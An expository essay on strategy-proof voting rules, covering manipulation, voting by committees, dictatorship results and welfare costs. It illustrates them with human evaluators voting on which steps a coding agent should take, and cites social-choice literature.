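People often vote for something other than their favourite because they think their favourite can't win. The third evaluator in the first section's plurality example did this. Her favourite, the deletion, was on the ballot, but she gave it up because of how the others were voting.

Ruth could not vote for her favourite plan because the constraint ruled it out. Her vote for both steps, her best feasible plan, is honest whatever she believes about Omar and Ines. She would be voting tactically only if she chose a feasible plan she liked less.

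The honest ballots in the plurality example were the same as those of Ruth, Omar and Ines: one for neither step, one for the backup alone and one for both. Majority voting on each step selects the backup alone. The evaluator in the plurality example ranked the plans both, backup, neither, so this rule would have given her the compromise she wanted without lying. Ruth also votes for both, but she gets the plan she likes least. An organiser who sees only the ballots can't tell which kind of evaluator voted for both.

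The tactics also differ, because a voter who compromises usually moves towards the others, whereas Ruth has to jump past Omar's plan to the opposite end of the line. Her false ballot suggests that she opposes the deletion, which is the only step she wants. Even her honest ballot would mislead a developer who took it as evidence that she likes backups.

### What an evaluator needs to know about the others

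Ruth's lie is a gamble if she doesn't know how the others will vote. The table shows what happens for each combination of their votes.

| The other two votes | Result if Ruth votes for both | Result if Ruth votes for neither | Ruth's gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Neither, neither | Neither | Neither | 0 |
| Neither, backup | Backup | Neither | +2 |
| Backup, backup | Backup | Backup | 0 |
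| Neither, both | Both | Neither | −1 |
| Backup, both | Both | Backup | −3 |
| Both, both | Both | Both | 0 |

Suppose she thinks each colleague votes independently and is as likely to vote for neither step as for the backup. Then the lie improves her expected outcome only if each colleague has a less than 20% chance of voting for both steps.

Research on strategic voting typically assumes that the strategist knows everybody else's vote. Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, give the realistic example of a hiring committee whose members report their rankings in turn, so the last to speak has heard all the others. They propose discouraging lies by leaving voters unsure which of several reasonable rules will apply. This wouldn't always deter Ruth. If Omar and Ines vote as before, her lie gains her 2 under majority voting and loses her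 nothing under unanimity, so uncertainty between those two rules gives her no reason to be honest.

Ruth can also benefit from lying with much less than full knowledge of the other votes. If she is sure that nobody else will vote for the deletion, only the first three rows of the table remain, and in those rows her lie sometimes helps and never hurts. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, call such a false vote a dominating manipulation. They show that under many common voting rules, a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no dominating manipulation. With full information, a computer can quickly find one if it exists. When the voter is missing even a small part of the others' rankings, the problem is NP-hard for many common rules, so no known method is always fast. That difficulty protects large elections more than a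 vote among three people on three plans.

An evaluator may know what the others want without knowing how they will vote. *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?* (2018) points out that the definition of a dominating manipulation assumes that everybody else votes truthfully. Suppose Ines, like Ruth, wants a deletion without a backup, but values the backup at −3 and the deletion at 2. Her best feasible plan is neither step (0), followed by both steps (−1) and the backup alone (−3). If everyone votes honestly, the backup alone wins, which is the worst plan for Ines and for Ruth. Either of them could prevent this by switching her vote, Ruth to neither step or Ines to both steps. But if they both switch without telling each other, each plan again gets one vote and the backup alone wins.

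An evaluator who knows nothing about the other votes can compare the best and worst results that each of her ballots allows. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, study lies that look attractive on this basis. A lie that can benefit her is an obvious manipulation if its best possible result is better than honesty's best, or its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. Under majority voting, any of the three plans can win whether Ruth votes for both steps or for neither. The best and worst cases are the same for both ballots, so her lie isn't an obvious manipulation.

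The manipulation becomes obvious if the backup and the deletion each need all three votes. Ruth can then block both steps and guarantee herself 0 by voting for neither, whereas an honest vote risks −2. In the example with the two tasks, however, unanimity doesn't create an obvious manipulation. Doing nothing is the worst case however Ruth votes, and only an honest vote can get her the task she prefers. Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that there is no obvious manipulation under any rule that keeps a fixed status quo unless everybody names the same alternative.

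So honest voting may be quite common under majority rule among strangers who vote once, but colleagues who review an agent's plans every week will probably learn who tends to vote for deletions.

### Letting evaluators name infeasible bundles

An organiser could let Ruth vote for a deletion without a backup and impose the constraint only on the result. Endriss (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, separates the conditions on each person's ballot from those on the collective decision. In a talk on the paper, Endriss gives the example of a five-member council that votes on a school, a theatre and a car park. The council can't afford all three, but members may vote for all three, and Björn does. The school and the theatre each get three votes and the car park gets four, so majority voting selects all three despite the budget.

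If Björn had to submit an affordable ballot, dropping the school or the theatre would make the result affordable. Dropping the car park would still leave each project with three votes out of five, so the result would be unaffordable. Requiring feasible ballots doesn't guarantee a feasible result here, but allowing infeasible ones means the organiser has to repair the result more often. Endriss proposes several rules that approximate what the majority wants when that is infeasible.

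Being free to name her favourite helps Ruth at first. She votes for the deletion alone, Omar for the backup alone and Ines for neither, so each step gets one vote. The agent does nothing and Ruth gets 0, the same as if she had lied on the original ballot.

Suppose Omar votes for both steps instead. The deletion gets two votes and the backup gets one, but the agent can't delete without a backup. The organiser could repair the result by dropping the deletion. Ruth would then get 0, but if she had voted for both steps, both would have won and she would have got 1. So she has a reason to hide her favourite and cast her old second-best ballot after all.

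The organiser could add the missing backup instead. Ruth then never gains by lying, but another evaluator can. Suppose this evaluator values the backup at −3 and the deletion at 2, and one of her two colleagues votes for both steps while the other votes for neither. If she honestly votes for the deletion alone, the deletion wins, the organiser adds the backup, and she gets −1. If she votes for neither step, nothing happens and she gets 0.

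If evaluators may have any additive preferences, a repair that takes infeasible favourites into account will let some evaluator in some profile gain by misreporting. This follows from a result that Barberà and colleagues carry over from their earlier work. Under that result, a strategy-proof rule can depend only on each evaluator's best bundle among those that can win, even if everyone submits a complete ranking of all combinations, feasible or not.

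The team could still ask about infeasible favourites without counting the answers as votes. If it learned that Ruth wants the deletion and objects only to how long the backup takes, it might look for a faster way to make backups.

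## Which rules leave no reason to misreport?

Ruth had a reason to lie only because the agent must back up the database before deleting tables. Without that constraint, all eight combinations of the backup, the deletion and the report would be feasible, and majority voting on each step would be strategy-proof. Ruth would vote for the deletion and against the backup. Her vote on one step would not affect the others, so she could never gain by changing it.

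In *Voting by Committees* (1991), Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou identified all the rules that work this way. Under voting by committees, each evaluator votes for a bundle, and the rule includes an item exactly when the evaluators who voted for it form a winning coalition for that item. Each item has its own list of winning coalitions. Any group that contains a winning coalition is also winning, so an extra vote never hurts an item.

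Majority voting and unanimity are two examples. The lists can differ between items. A team might let any one person add a report, but allow a deletion only if the database's owner and at least one colleague vote for it.

The 1991 theorem, as Barberà and colleagues restate it, covers evaluators with additive or separable preferences. If every bundle is feasible and every bundle can win, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is voting by committees. With three evaluators, each item has 18 possible lists of winning coalitions, so there are 18³, or 5,832, strategy-proof rules for the agent's three optional steps. Only 27 of them treat the evaluators alike, by requiring one, two or three votes for each step.

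### Splitting a decision into sections

Strategy-proof rules are still voting by committees when some bundles are infeasible, with each evaluator voting for her best feasible bundle. But the lists of winning coalitions for different items must now be compatible. Barberà and colleagues derive the compatibility conditions by splitting the decision into parts that don't constrain each other.

An active component of a group of items is the part of some feasible bundle that lies inside the group, and it may be empty. A group is a section if all its active components can be combined with exactly the same choices outside it. The minimal Cartesian decomposition divides the items into the smallest possible sections. Every set of feasible bundles has only one such decomposition, because if there were two, their sections would overlap and we could split at least one section further.

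In the coding example, the deletion and the backup together form a section with three active components: neither step, the backup alone, and both steps. Neither step is a section by itself, because the choice about one affects the options for the other. If the agent deletes tables, it has to make a backup, and if it doesn't delete them, the backup is optional. Leaving out the backup rules out the deletion. Each of the three components can be combined with a report or chosen without one.

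The agent can send the report or not, so the report is a section with two active components. The agent always runs the tests, so they are a section with only one. The minimal Cartesian decomposition is therefore {tests}, {backup, deletion} and {report}.

We can check a decomposition by multiplying the number of active components in each section. Here 1 × 3 × 2 gives 6, the number of feasible plans. Treating the backup and the deletion as separate sections would give 1 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, which includes the two forbidden plans.

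### Two choices or a dictator

Theorem 1 of Barberà and colleagues covers additive preferences. It applies to the bundles that can win under a given rule, and for now we can assume that every feasible bundle can win. The rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is voting by committees and meets these conditions:

- In a section with two active components, items in the same component have the same winning coalitions.
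- If two items are in different components of such a section, their winning coalitions are mutually exclusive: when a coalition wins for one item, the remaining evaluators don't win for the other.
- In a section with more than two active components, one evaluator decides everything.

For the coding agent, a single evaluator must therefore choose among neither step, the backup alone and both steps. The group can still decide on the report by majority or by any other committee rule. There are three possible dictators and 18 lists of winning coalitions for the report, so 54 of the 5,832 rules are strategy-proof.

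The next table applies the theorem to some common constraints, assuming that each forms a section of its own.

| Constraint | Active components | Strategy-proof rules under additive preferences |
|---|---:|---|
| An item is always included | 1 | Nothing to decide |
| An item is optional | 2 | Any winning coalitions |
| Both of two items or neither | 2 | Any winning coalitions, the same for both items |
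| Exactly one of two items | 2 | Majority of an odd number of evaluators, or another rule that always picks one |
| At most one of two items | 3 | Dictator |
| One item requires another | 3 | Dictator |
| At least one of three items | 7 | Dictator |
| Exactly three of ten items | 120 | Dictator |

When exactly one of two items must be chosen, mutually exclusive coalitions prevent both items from winning but allow both to lose. Barberà and colleagues overlook this in an illustration with two voters, where each item needs both votes to win. If the voters disagree, neither item wins, which violates the constraint. So whenever a coalition fails to win for one item, the remaining evaluators must win for the other.

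The earlier choice between the slow tests and the search for security holes allows at most one of the two, so it needs a dictator. Adding the documentation as a third option under the 50-minute budget gives five feasible bundles. They all belong to one section, and that section also needs a dictator.

A dictator over one section can be acceptable, because different sections can have different dictators. A team might be happy for the person responsible for the database to decide on backups and deletions while someone else decides which tests to run. A dictator over which three of ten responses a public system shows would be much harder to accept, because that section is the whole decision.

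### Why three choices need a dictator

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which only a dictatorship leaves evaluators no reason to misreport when at least three options can win and evaluators may rank them in any order. Additive preferences rule out most rankings of the six plans, but they allow all six rankings of the three choices in the section with the backup and the deletion.

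| Value of backup | Value of deletion | Ranking, best first |
|---:|---:|---|
| −1 | −1 | Neither, backup, both |
| −2 | 1 | Neither, both, backup |
| 1 | −2 | Backup, neither, both |
| 2 | −1 | Backup, both, neither |
| 1 | 1 | Both, backup, neither |
| −1 | 2 | Both, neither, backup |

Barberà and colleagues call three such options a free triple. Majority voting would be strategy-proof if nobody could hold either of the two rankings that put the backup last. Only people whose favourite is infeasible can hold those rankings.

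A rule for the whole plan is strategy-proof only if its rule for each section is. Suppose an evaluator could get a better result on the backup and the deletion by lying about her preferences there. She could still give her true preferences about the report, so the result for that section would stay the same. With additive preferences, she would then prefer the whole plan she got by lying.

The hard part of the proof is showing that every section with more than two active components contains a free triple. The proof starts from an infeasible combination that is one item away from a feasible one, then works through several cases. A triple is easier to find when a system must show exactly three of ten responses. If all evaluators value responses A and B very highly, dislike five of the others, and would like one of C, D and E as the third, then their three favorite sets are A and B with C, D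 or E, and they can rank these sets in any order.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is also a special case of Theorem 1. Suppose a group must choose one of several options that have nothing in common. We can treat each option as an item and require that the bundle contain exactly one. Any ranking of the options is then additive, since we can give the items values in the same order. With more than two options, there is one section with more than two active components, so a strategy-proof rule must have a dictator. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so this isn't an independent proof of it.

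Describing options by their features can sometimes remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose a developer has four responses: short and formal, short and casual, long and formal, and long and casual. If the evaluators' preferences are additive over length and tone, they can decide each feature by majority vote and have no reason to lie. This doesn't work if some evaluators like short responses only when the tone is casual. Labelling four unrelated responses with two features doesn't help either, because the evaluators' preferences must be additive over those features.

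Under other rules, an evaluator can gain substantially by lying. Reffgen's *Essays on Strategy-proof Social Choice* (2011) strengthens the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by showing that under any non-dictatorial rule in which at least three options can win, some evaluator can sometimes get her best or second-best option by lying. The result doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Preferences that cross sections

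Theorem 2 of Barberà and colleagues applies to rules under which at least three bundles can win, when evaluators may have any separable preferences. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is voting by committees and either one evaluator decides everything or every section contains just one item. In the second case, each item that can appear is either always included or can be included or left out independently of the others. The backup and the deletion share a section, so the only strategy-proof rules under which all six plans can win are the three full dictatorships.

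The separable evaluator in the first section's table, here called Dana, shows why. She prefers having both the backup and the deletion to having neither, but only if there is a report. With additive preferences, her choice between both and neither couldn't depend on the report.

Suppose Dana and one colleague use a rule that Theorem 1 would allow. Dana alone decides on the backup and the deletion, and a report needs both votes. Her best feasible plan includes all three steps, so she honestly votes for all three. Her colleague votes for the backup and the deletion but not the report, so the agent makes the backup and deletes the tables without a report. This outcome is worth −1 to Dana. If she had voted for tests only, the agent would have run only the tests, which is worth 0 to her. This is Example 3 of Barberà and colleagues, with steps in place of abstract objects.

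Dana controls the section completely, but she still gains by misreporting what she wants from it, because she can't say on her ballot that the tables should be deleted only if there will be a report.

Holding the vote on the report first and letting Dana choose afterwards only moves the incentive to lie from her to her colleague. Dana would always get her best option given the result. But her colleague might like the report and hate the deletion. If he knows that a report will lead Dana to delete the tables, he has a reason to vote against the report even though he likes it.

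Theorem 2 is a worst-case result and assumes only that the evaluators might include people like Dana. The rules from Theorem 1 are strategy-proof for some people whose preferences aren't additive or even separable. They require only that each evaluator's ranking of the choices in one section doesn't depend on what happens in the other sections. Someone who values a backup only if the agent is about to delete something meets this requirement, because both steps are in the same section. Someone who wants a report only after a deletion violates it, because the report is in a different section.

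### Giving up a feasible plan

So far, every feasible bundle could win. A designer can also exclude some of them from ever winning, and Barberà and colleagues point out that we can then treat these bundles as infeasible. Excluding bundles sometimes removes the need for a dictator.

Suppose the team forbids the agent to make a backup without deleting the old tables. Four plans remain, because the agent must now do both steps or neither, and can send a report or not. The section with the backup and the deletion has two active components, so Theorem 1 allows majority voting as long as the two steps have the same winning coalitions. In effect, the evaluators cast one yes-or-no vote on the backup and deletion together, and another on the report.

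Ruth values the package at 3 − 2 = 1, so she votes for it. Ines votes against. Omar would prefer the backup alone, but that is no longer possible. He votes for the package if he values the backup more than he dislikes the deletion, and against it otherwise. None of the three can gain by lying. There are 18 possible lists of winning coalitions for the package and 18 for the report, so the team can choose from 324 strategy-proof rules instead of 54.

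The drawback is that the agent can never make a backup without deleting the tables, even if everybody wants that. Suppose all three evaluators value the backup at 2 and the deletion at −3. Each would get 2 from the backup alone, but the team has banned that option, so they vote down the package, which is worth −1, and get 0. The banned plan is also fairly cautious, since it makes a copy and destroys nothing.

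The repair fails if evaluators' preferences are only separable. Suppose Dana and two colleagues vote on a package and a report. One colleague wants the package without the report, and the other wants neither. Dana honestly votes for both. The package passes two to one, but the report fails two to one, so she gets −1. If she votes against the package, it fails too, and she gets 0.

The team could instead give up one of the other two choices. If the agent always makes a backup, the deletion and the report can each be included or left out regardless of the other. If the agent never deletes anything, the same is true of the backup and the report. In both cases every section contains a single item, so majority voting is strategy-proof even for people like Dana.

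| Choices the team allows | Plans left | Additive preferences | Separable preferences |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Neither, backup alone, both | 6 | One evaluator decides on the backup and the deletion; the group can vote on the report | One evaluator decides everything |
| Neither, both | 4 | Majority votes on the package and the report | One evaluator decides everything |
| Backup alone, both | 4 | Majority votes on the deletion and the report | Majority votes on the deletion and the report |
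| Neither, backup alone | 4 | Majority votes on the backup and the report | Majority votes on the backup and the report |

Always making a backup looks like the best of these repairs for most teams, since a backup is usually a small burden and someone may need it later. Ruth wouldn't have to take the backup into account when she votes on the deletion. But she and everyone else would still bear that burden, even if they all wanted the agent only to run the tests.

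The team has to decide which choice to drop before it sees the ballots. If the ballots determined this, all three choices could still win under the procedure as a whole, so the theorems would apply to it.

Repairs must remove many more options from larger sections. If a system must show exactly three of ten responses and no voter may dictate any part of the decision, at most eight of the 120 possible sets can remain. The organiser could set aside four responses, arrange the other six in three pairs, and hold a majority vote on each pair. With additive preferences, nobody would have a reason to lie. But the result would depend heavily on the pairing, because two excellent responses in the same pair could never both win.

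### Letting chance decide

To avoid a permanent dictator, a group can use random dictatorship, in which the organiser picks an evaluator at random and adopts the feasible bundle she ranked highest. Every evaluator has a reason to be honest, because her ballot counts only if she is drawn, and then she gets what she voted for.

*Formation of committees under constraints through random voting rules* (Roy and Sadhukhan, 2021) studies random rules when the number of items in a bundle is limited. It calls a rule strategy-proof if, for every number k, no evaluator can raise the probability of getting one of her k best bundles by lying. Suppose there are at least three items, evaluators may have any separable preferences, and the size limit rules out at least one bundle. Then any strategy-proof rule under which every permitted bundle can win for certain must be a random dictatorship, which draws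 one evaluator and picks her favorite permitted bundle, so several people cannot influence the same result. The probabilities of drawing each evaluator can differ, and one of them may be 100%. The result holds even if the only limit is that a bundle must contain at least one item.

Roy and Sadhukhan also consider a weaker constraint, under which an unwanted bundle may win only if it is everyone's favourite. If only one bundle is unwanted, exactly one strategy-proof rule satisfies this constraint and always adopts a shared favourite. This rule includes an item from the unwanted bundle only if everyone wants that item, and any other item if at least one person wants it.

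For example, suppose the people drafting a constitution for a model want to avoid an empty list of principles. Under this rule, the constitution includes every principle that at least one of them wants. The rule treats everyone alike and doesn't involve chance, but it would produce very long constitutions. If there are two or more unwanted lists, no strategy-proof rule satisfies the softer constraint.

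These rules also don't protect against people who coordinate their lies. Suppose two drafters each want a different principle but would rather have an empty list than one with both principles, and everyone else wants an empty list. Honest voting produces both principles, but if the two drafters agree to vote for nothing, they get the empty list. Random dictatorship has a similar weakness, because two evaluators with different favourites can agree to vote for a bundle that both rank second, so that neither risks getting the other's favourite.

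### Items with more than two settings

Many decisions about an AI system have more than two options. The agent's report could be absent, short or detailed, and its backup could cover nothing, the old tables or the whole database. In *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, Le Breton and Sen (1999) consider such items when every combination of settings is possible. They prove that if evaluators have separable preferences without ties, and the set of preferences they may have is varied enough, then every strategy-proof rule consists of a separate rule for each item. Barberà and colleagues adapt this result to the sections in their proof.

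Deciding on each item separately doesn't rule out dictators. If evaluators may rank the three kinds of report in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the report alone. Svensson and Torstensson, in *Strategy-proof allocation of multiple public goods*, study choices of this kind, in which people may rank the options within each category however they like. They find that the combinations that can win always split in a unique way into independent parts, which may cover several categories, and that each part needs a dictator. (This can't apply to a part with just two options, where majority voting is strategy-proof.)

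Constraints can also rule out some combinations of settings, for instance if the agent may delete every table only after a full backup. Reffgen and Svensson (2012), in *Strategy-proof voting for multiple public goods*, characterise all the strategy-proof rules for such cases under additive preferences and under two kinds of separable preferences, one more restrictive than the other.

If preferences are additive, Theorem 1 also gives the answer when we treat each setting as a yes-or-no item and require exactly one setting per category. A report that can be absent, short or detailed then becomes a section with three active components, so a dictator must choose its setting. If the team drops one of the three settings, a majority can decide between the other two.

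If everyone's preferences over a setting are single-peaked, as they may well be for the length of a report, the group can adopt the median of their preferred values without giving anyone a reason to misreport. Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, look for the widest class of preferences for which a group can decide each item separately.

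Chatterji and Zeng give the example of a region that has to place several public facilities at stations along a railway. People in the countryside prefer stations closer to home. People in the city can reach all the city stations by metro, so they may rank those in any order, but they still prefer nearer stations outside the city. Chatterji and Zeng call such preferences hybrid. Under a condition on how varied the preferences are, they prove that when preferences are hybrid on every item, strategy-proof rules that respect unanimous favourites split into a separate rule for each item, and that no other class of preferences has this property. The result allows some preferences that aren't separable, but only for items with at least three settings, because hybrid preferences over yes-or-no items are separable.

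A group may also be able to divide a budget in any proportions it likes, as a city does when it can fund part of a project. Moreno and Moscoso (2001), in *A Gibbad-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies*, assume that everyone wants more of each good and that extra amounts become gradually less valuable. With two goods, a median rule can leave no one a reason to misreport. Each person names the amount of the first good in their ideal division, the group adopts the median, and the rest of the budget goes to the second good. With three or more goods and a fixed budget, any strategy-proof rule that never passes up a change that would help someone and hurt no one must always give the same person their favourite division.

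## What does honest voting cost in welfare?

Taking the median of the evaluators' favourite report lengths is one of many strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences, and not always the best. It gives the same weight to someone who slightly prefers no report and someone who badly needs one.

Economists compare voting rules by their expected welfare, the winning option's total value to all the evaluators, averaged over the preferences they might have. The first-best rule always picks the option with the highest total, but evaluators often have a reason to lie under it. The second-best rule has the highest expected welfare among rules that give nobody a reason to lie. The difference between the two is the expected welfare lost by ensuring honest voting.

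### A different majority for each option

Suppose five evaluators must choose between no report, a short report and a detailed one. Each evaluator's need for the information is a number $x$ between 0 and 1. No report is worth 0 to her, a short one $x - 0.3$, and a detailed one $2x - 1$. She therefore favours no report if $x$ is below 0.3, a detailed report if it is above 0.7, and a short one otherwise. The organiser knows only that each person's $x$ is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

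The first-best rule chooses no report if the average $x$ is below 0.3, a short report if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a detailed report if it is above 0.7. Suppose the five evaluators' values of $x$ are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.28, so the agent sends no report. But if the last evaluator claims that her value is 0.7, the average rises to 0.32 and she gets a short report, which is worth 0.2 to her.

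*Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2016) derives the second-best rule for choices like this one, where the options lie on a line and a single number determines each person's preferences. The group votes on the options in order, starting at one end. If enough people vote to stop at the first option, it wins. Otherwise the group drops it and votes on the next. The number of votes needed to stop never rises from one option to the next.

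An honest evaluator votes no until her favourite comes up, then votes yes to it and everything after it. She can't gain by voting yes too early if the others vote honestly too. Her early vote matters only if it stops the process at a shorter report than she wants. Everyone else who voted to stop will do so again in later rounds, when stopping takes no more votes than before, so she can get her favourite or something closer to it by waiting. Voting no after her favourite comes up can only produce a longer report than she wants.

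The organiser sets each threshold by comparing average gains and losses. Evaluators with $x$ below 0.3 lose 0.15 on average if they get a short report instead of none, and the others gain 0.35. With $s$ people in the first group, stopping at no report is better if $0.15s$ is more than $0.35(5 - s)$, which means $s$ must be above 3.5. So no report needs four votes. In general, with $n$ evaluators, the threshold for stopping is

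$$\left\lceil n \, \frac{g}{g + \ell} \right\rceil,$$

where $g$ is the average gain from moving on to the next option among those who want to, $\ell$ is the average loss among the rest, and the brackets mean rounding up. In the second vote $g$ is 0.15 and $\ell$ is 0.35, so the short report needs only two votes.

The organiser could also hold a single vote in which each of the five evaluators names a favourite. She would add four fixed ballots (one for no report, two for a short one and one for a detailed one) and take the median of all nine. With five evaluators and three options, there are 15 such rules that treat evaluators alike and respect unanimous favourites. Gershkov and colleagues count 47,698,420 such rules for the German parliament's 1991 vote on where to put the capital, with 658 members and four options.

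The table shows how some rules perform in the example.

| Rule | Expected total value |
|---|---:|
| First best, if everyone were honest | 1.031 |
| Second best (four votes, then two) | 1.018 |
| Always send a short report | 1.000 |
| Ordinary median | 0.952 |

Honest voting reduces welfare by only about 1.3% here. The median rule reduces it by nearly 8%, which is worse than sending a short report without asking anyone, because it lets three people out of five impose an extreme option. The second-best rule also makes mistakes. With the five numbers above, it chooses the short report, whose total value is −0.1, because only three people vote for no report.

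Some legislatures already use voting thresholds that depend on the option. Gershkov and colleagues report that Nebraska's legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by a simple majority, but needs a three-quarters majority for larger increases up to 5% and a referendum for anything higher.

If evaluators' preferences are independent, the welfare loss from requiring honest voting disappears as the group grows. This result is of limited use, because the average preference of a very large group is then almost certain in advance and the organiser hardly needs a vote. Independence is also doubtful for people who judge AI outputs, since labellers often work from the same instructions and notice the same flaws. Gershkov and colleagues extend their method to some cases in which preferences depend on a shared unknown circumstance. In large groups of this kind, no fixed majority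 threshold approaches the first best in general, but thresholds that differ between options can do so under further conditions.

Choosing the thresholds is also difficult in practice, because a developer must first know how strongly people on each side feel. The votes can't show this, so the developer must learn it elsewhere, such as from earlier surveys in which nobody had a reason to exaggerate. A single number may describe preferences over the length of a report or how much freedom to give an agent, but it can't describe preferences over sets of three responses out of ten.

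### Quotas for the features of a bundle

*Optimal Voting Mechanisms on Generalized Single-Peaked Domains* (Rachidi, 2020) extends the method to options that don't lie on a line. Under voting by properties, the group answers yes-or-no questions about the winner, such as whether it includes a deletion, each with its own quota. The second-best quotas again balance average gains against average losses. Rachidi assumes that evaluators' preferences are independent and that the value of changing one feature doesn't depend on the others. A third assumption ensures that the quotas are compatible.

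This fits the earlier repair, in which the agent always makes a backup and the team votes separately on the deletion and the report. Suppose people who want the deletion gain 1 from it on average, and people who don't want it lose 3. With five evaluators, the deletion should need four votes, because with only three, the supporters would gain 3 in total while the two opponents lost 6.

Rachidi also works through a case with a constraint. A government chooses one of three levels for its railways and one of three for its roads, and the road level may not exceed the rail level, which leaves six combinations. Suppose that, for either network, a person wants at least the middle level if she values it above 0.3 and the top level if she values it above 0.7. Each of five voters is equally likely to have any pair of values between 0 and 1, as long as she values rail at least as much as roads. Rachidi's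 formula then gives these quotas:

| Decision | Votes needed, of five |
|---|---:|
| Keep rail at the lowest level | 5 |
| Keep rail at or below the middle level | 3 |
| Keep roads at the lowest level | 3 |
| Keep roads at or below the middle level | 1 |

The result always satisfies the constraint. Anyone who wants rail at or below some level also wants roads at or below it, and the quota for roads is never higher than the quota for rail. So whenever the voters keep rail at or below a level, they also keep roads at or below it.

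This argument works only if everyone values rail at least as much as roads, so that everyone's favourite combination is feasible. An agent that may delete only as much data as it has backed up faces the same kind of constraint. In that case, everyone would have to value backups at least as much as deletions, but Ruth wants a deletion and dislikes backups. Rachidi's quotas therefore don't solve the problem of second-best ballots.

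### The cost when favourites can be infeasible

We can calculate how much welfare honest voting loses for evaluators like Ruth by returning to the choice between neither step, the backup alone, and both. We listed six pairs of values for the backup and the deletion in the previous section, one for each ranking of the three choices. In each, the best choice is worth 1 more than the middle one, which is worth 1 more than the worst. Suppose there are three evaluators, each equally likely to have any of the six pairs.

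The first-best choice gives an average total welfare of 1.5. If one evaluator decides, she gets 1 on average and the other two together get 0. If the team drops one of the three choices and decides between the other two by majority, the average total is also 1. No deterministic strategy-proof rule does better, so requiring one loses a third of the achievable welfare.

Larger panels should avoid letting one evaluator dictate the choice. With 101 evaluators, the first-best choice yields total welfare of about 8.5, a majority vote between two choices yields about 5.4, and a dictator still yields 1.

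### Guarantees for rules that use chance

Lotteries give designers more honest rules to choose from, but few good ones. Gibbard showed in 1977 that every honest rule that uses chance and only the voters' rankings is a mixture of rules that depend on one voter's ballot and rules under which only two fixed options can win. When three evaluators decide on the backup and the deletion, neither kind of rule achieves more than 1, so no mixture does either.

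That calculation averages over equally likely preferences. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, study the worst case instead. They give each voter's best option a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, allow any values in between, and ask what fraction of the highest possible welfare an honest rule can guarantee. With $m$ options, they find an honest rule that guarantees a fraction of at least $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$.

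Three times out of four, their rule ignores the ballots and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws one voter at random and picks at random from her top $\sqrt{m}$ options, rounded down. As under random dictatorship, nobody has a reason to lie. Looking beyond first choices helps when an option is almost everyone's second choice but few people's first.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also prove that, with $m$ options and many voters, no honest rule based on rankings guarantees more than a constant times $m^{-2/3}$ of the best possible welfare. Even with ratings, no honest rule guarantees 94% of it for every number of options.

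These fractions become tiny when each option is a bundle. If a system must show three of ten responses, $m$ is 120 and the guarantee is about 1.0% of the achievable welfare, compared with 0.8% for picking a set at random. With fewer than about 53 options, the formula gives a lower guarantee than picking at random, so it isn't useful for the agent's six plans. Without constraints, each additional optional item doubles $m$, which reduces the guarantee by about 40%.

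A developer who runs a panel is unlikely to want to ignore it three times out of four. The worst case also allows voters to value bundles in any way. If their preferences are additive, the guarantee still holds, but the upper bound may not, because its proof may rely on non-additive preferences.

### Why ratings may not help

Asking evaluators how much they care about each option, for instance with a score out of ten, can't reduce the welfare loss under any strategy-proof rule that doesn't involve chance. If two sets of scores with the same ranking produced different winners, an evaluator with that ranking would submit whichever set got her the winner she preferred.

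A voting rule can use ratings and still encourage honesty if it chooses partly at random. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one evaluator rates her best option 1, her worst 0 and the middle one $\theta$. The rule picks her best option with probability $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\theta^2}{4}$, the middle one with probability $\frac{\theta}{2}$, and the worst otherwise. If her true rating is $\theta$ and she reports $\theta'$, she loses $(\theta - \theta')^2/4$ in expectation, so honesty is best. But this honesty comes with a welfare loss, because the rule picks her worst option at least a quarter of the time.

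Ehlers and colleagues show that continuity conditions limit how an honest rule can use ratings. If small changes in ratings never cause sudden jumps in the probabilities while the ranking stays the same, an honest rule must ignore the scale of each person's ratings, so doubling all her scores or adding 3 to each changes nothing. A stronger condition, uniform continuity, sets the same limit on how far a small change in ratings can move the probabilities, whether the ratings are low or high. Under that condition, only rankings can affect an honest rule's result.

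The example above fails the stronger condition when all the ratings are close to zero. Ratings of 0.001, 0.0008 and 0 are almost the same as 0.001, 0.0002 and 0, but the rule treats them as very different preferences. This seems a weak objection if the form makes everyone rate their best option 1 and their worst 0, since nobody can then submit such ratings. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen find that, with three options and many voters, an honest rule can guarantee more than 66% with ratings, but at most 64.1% with rankings alone.

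Ehlers and colleagues show, however, that under mild conditions honesty isn't optimal when the option with the highest total score wins, even for an evaluator who doesn't know the other scores and expects everyone else to be honest. A developer who averages scores out of ten should expect exaggeration if the evaluators care about the outcome.

### Honesty when the other votes are uncertain

Strategy-proofness requires honest voting to be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for an evaluator whatever the others do. Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker condition that requires honesty to be best only on average, given what the evaluator believes about the others' preferences and assuming that they vote honestly too.

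If evaluators' preferences are independent and symmetric across options, no option is expected to be more popular than another before the vote. *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim, 2013) shows that in this case, any ranking-based rule that no other such rule improves on for everybody can be matched by a rule that gives each evaluator the same expected value and makes honesty an equilibrium. Every option is equally likely to be ahead on the others' ballots, so an evaluator does best by giving the most points to her favorite.

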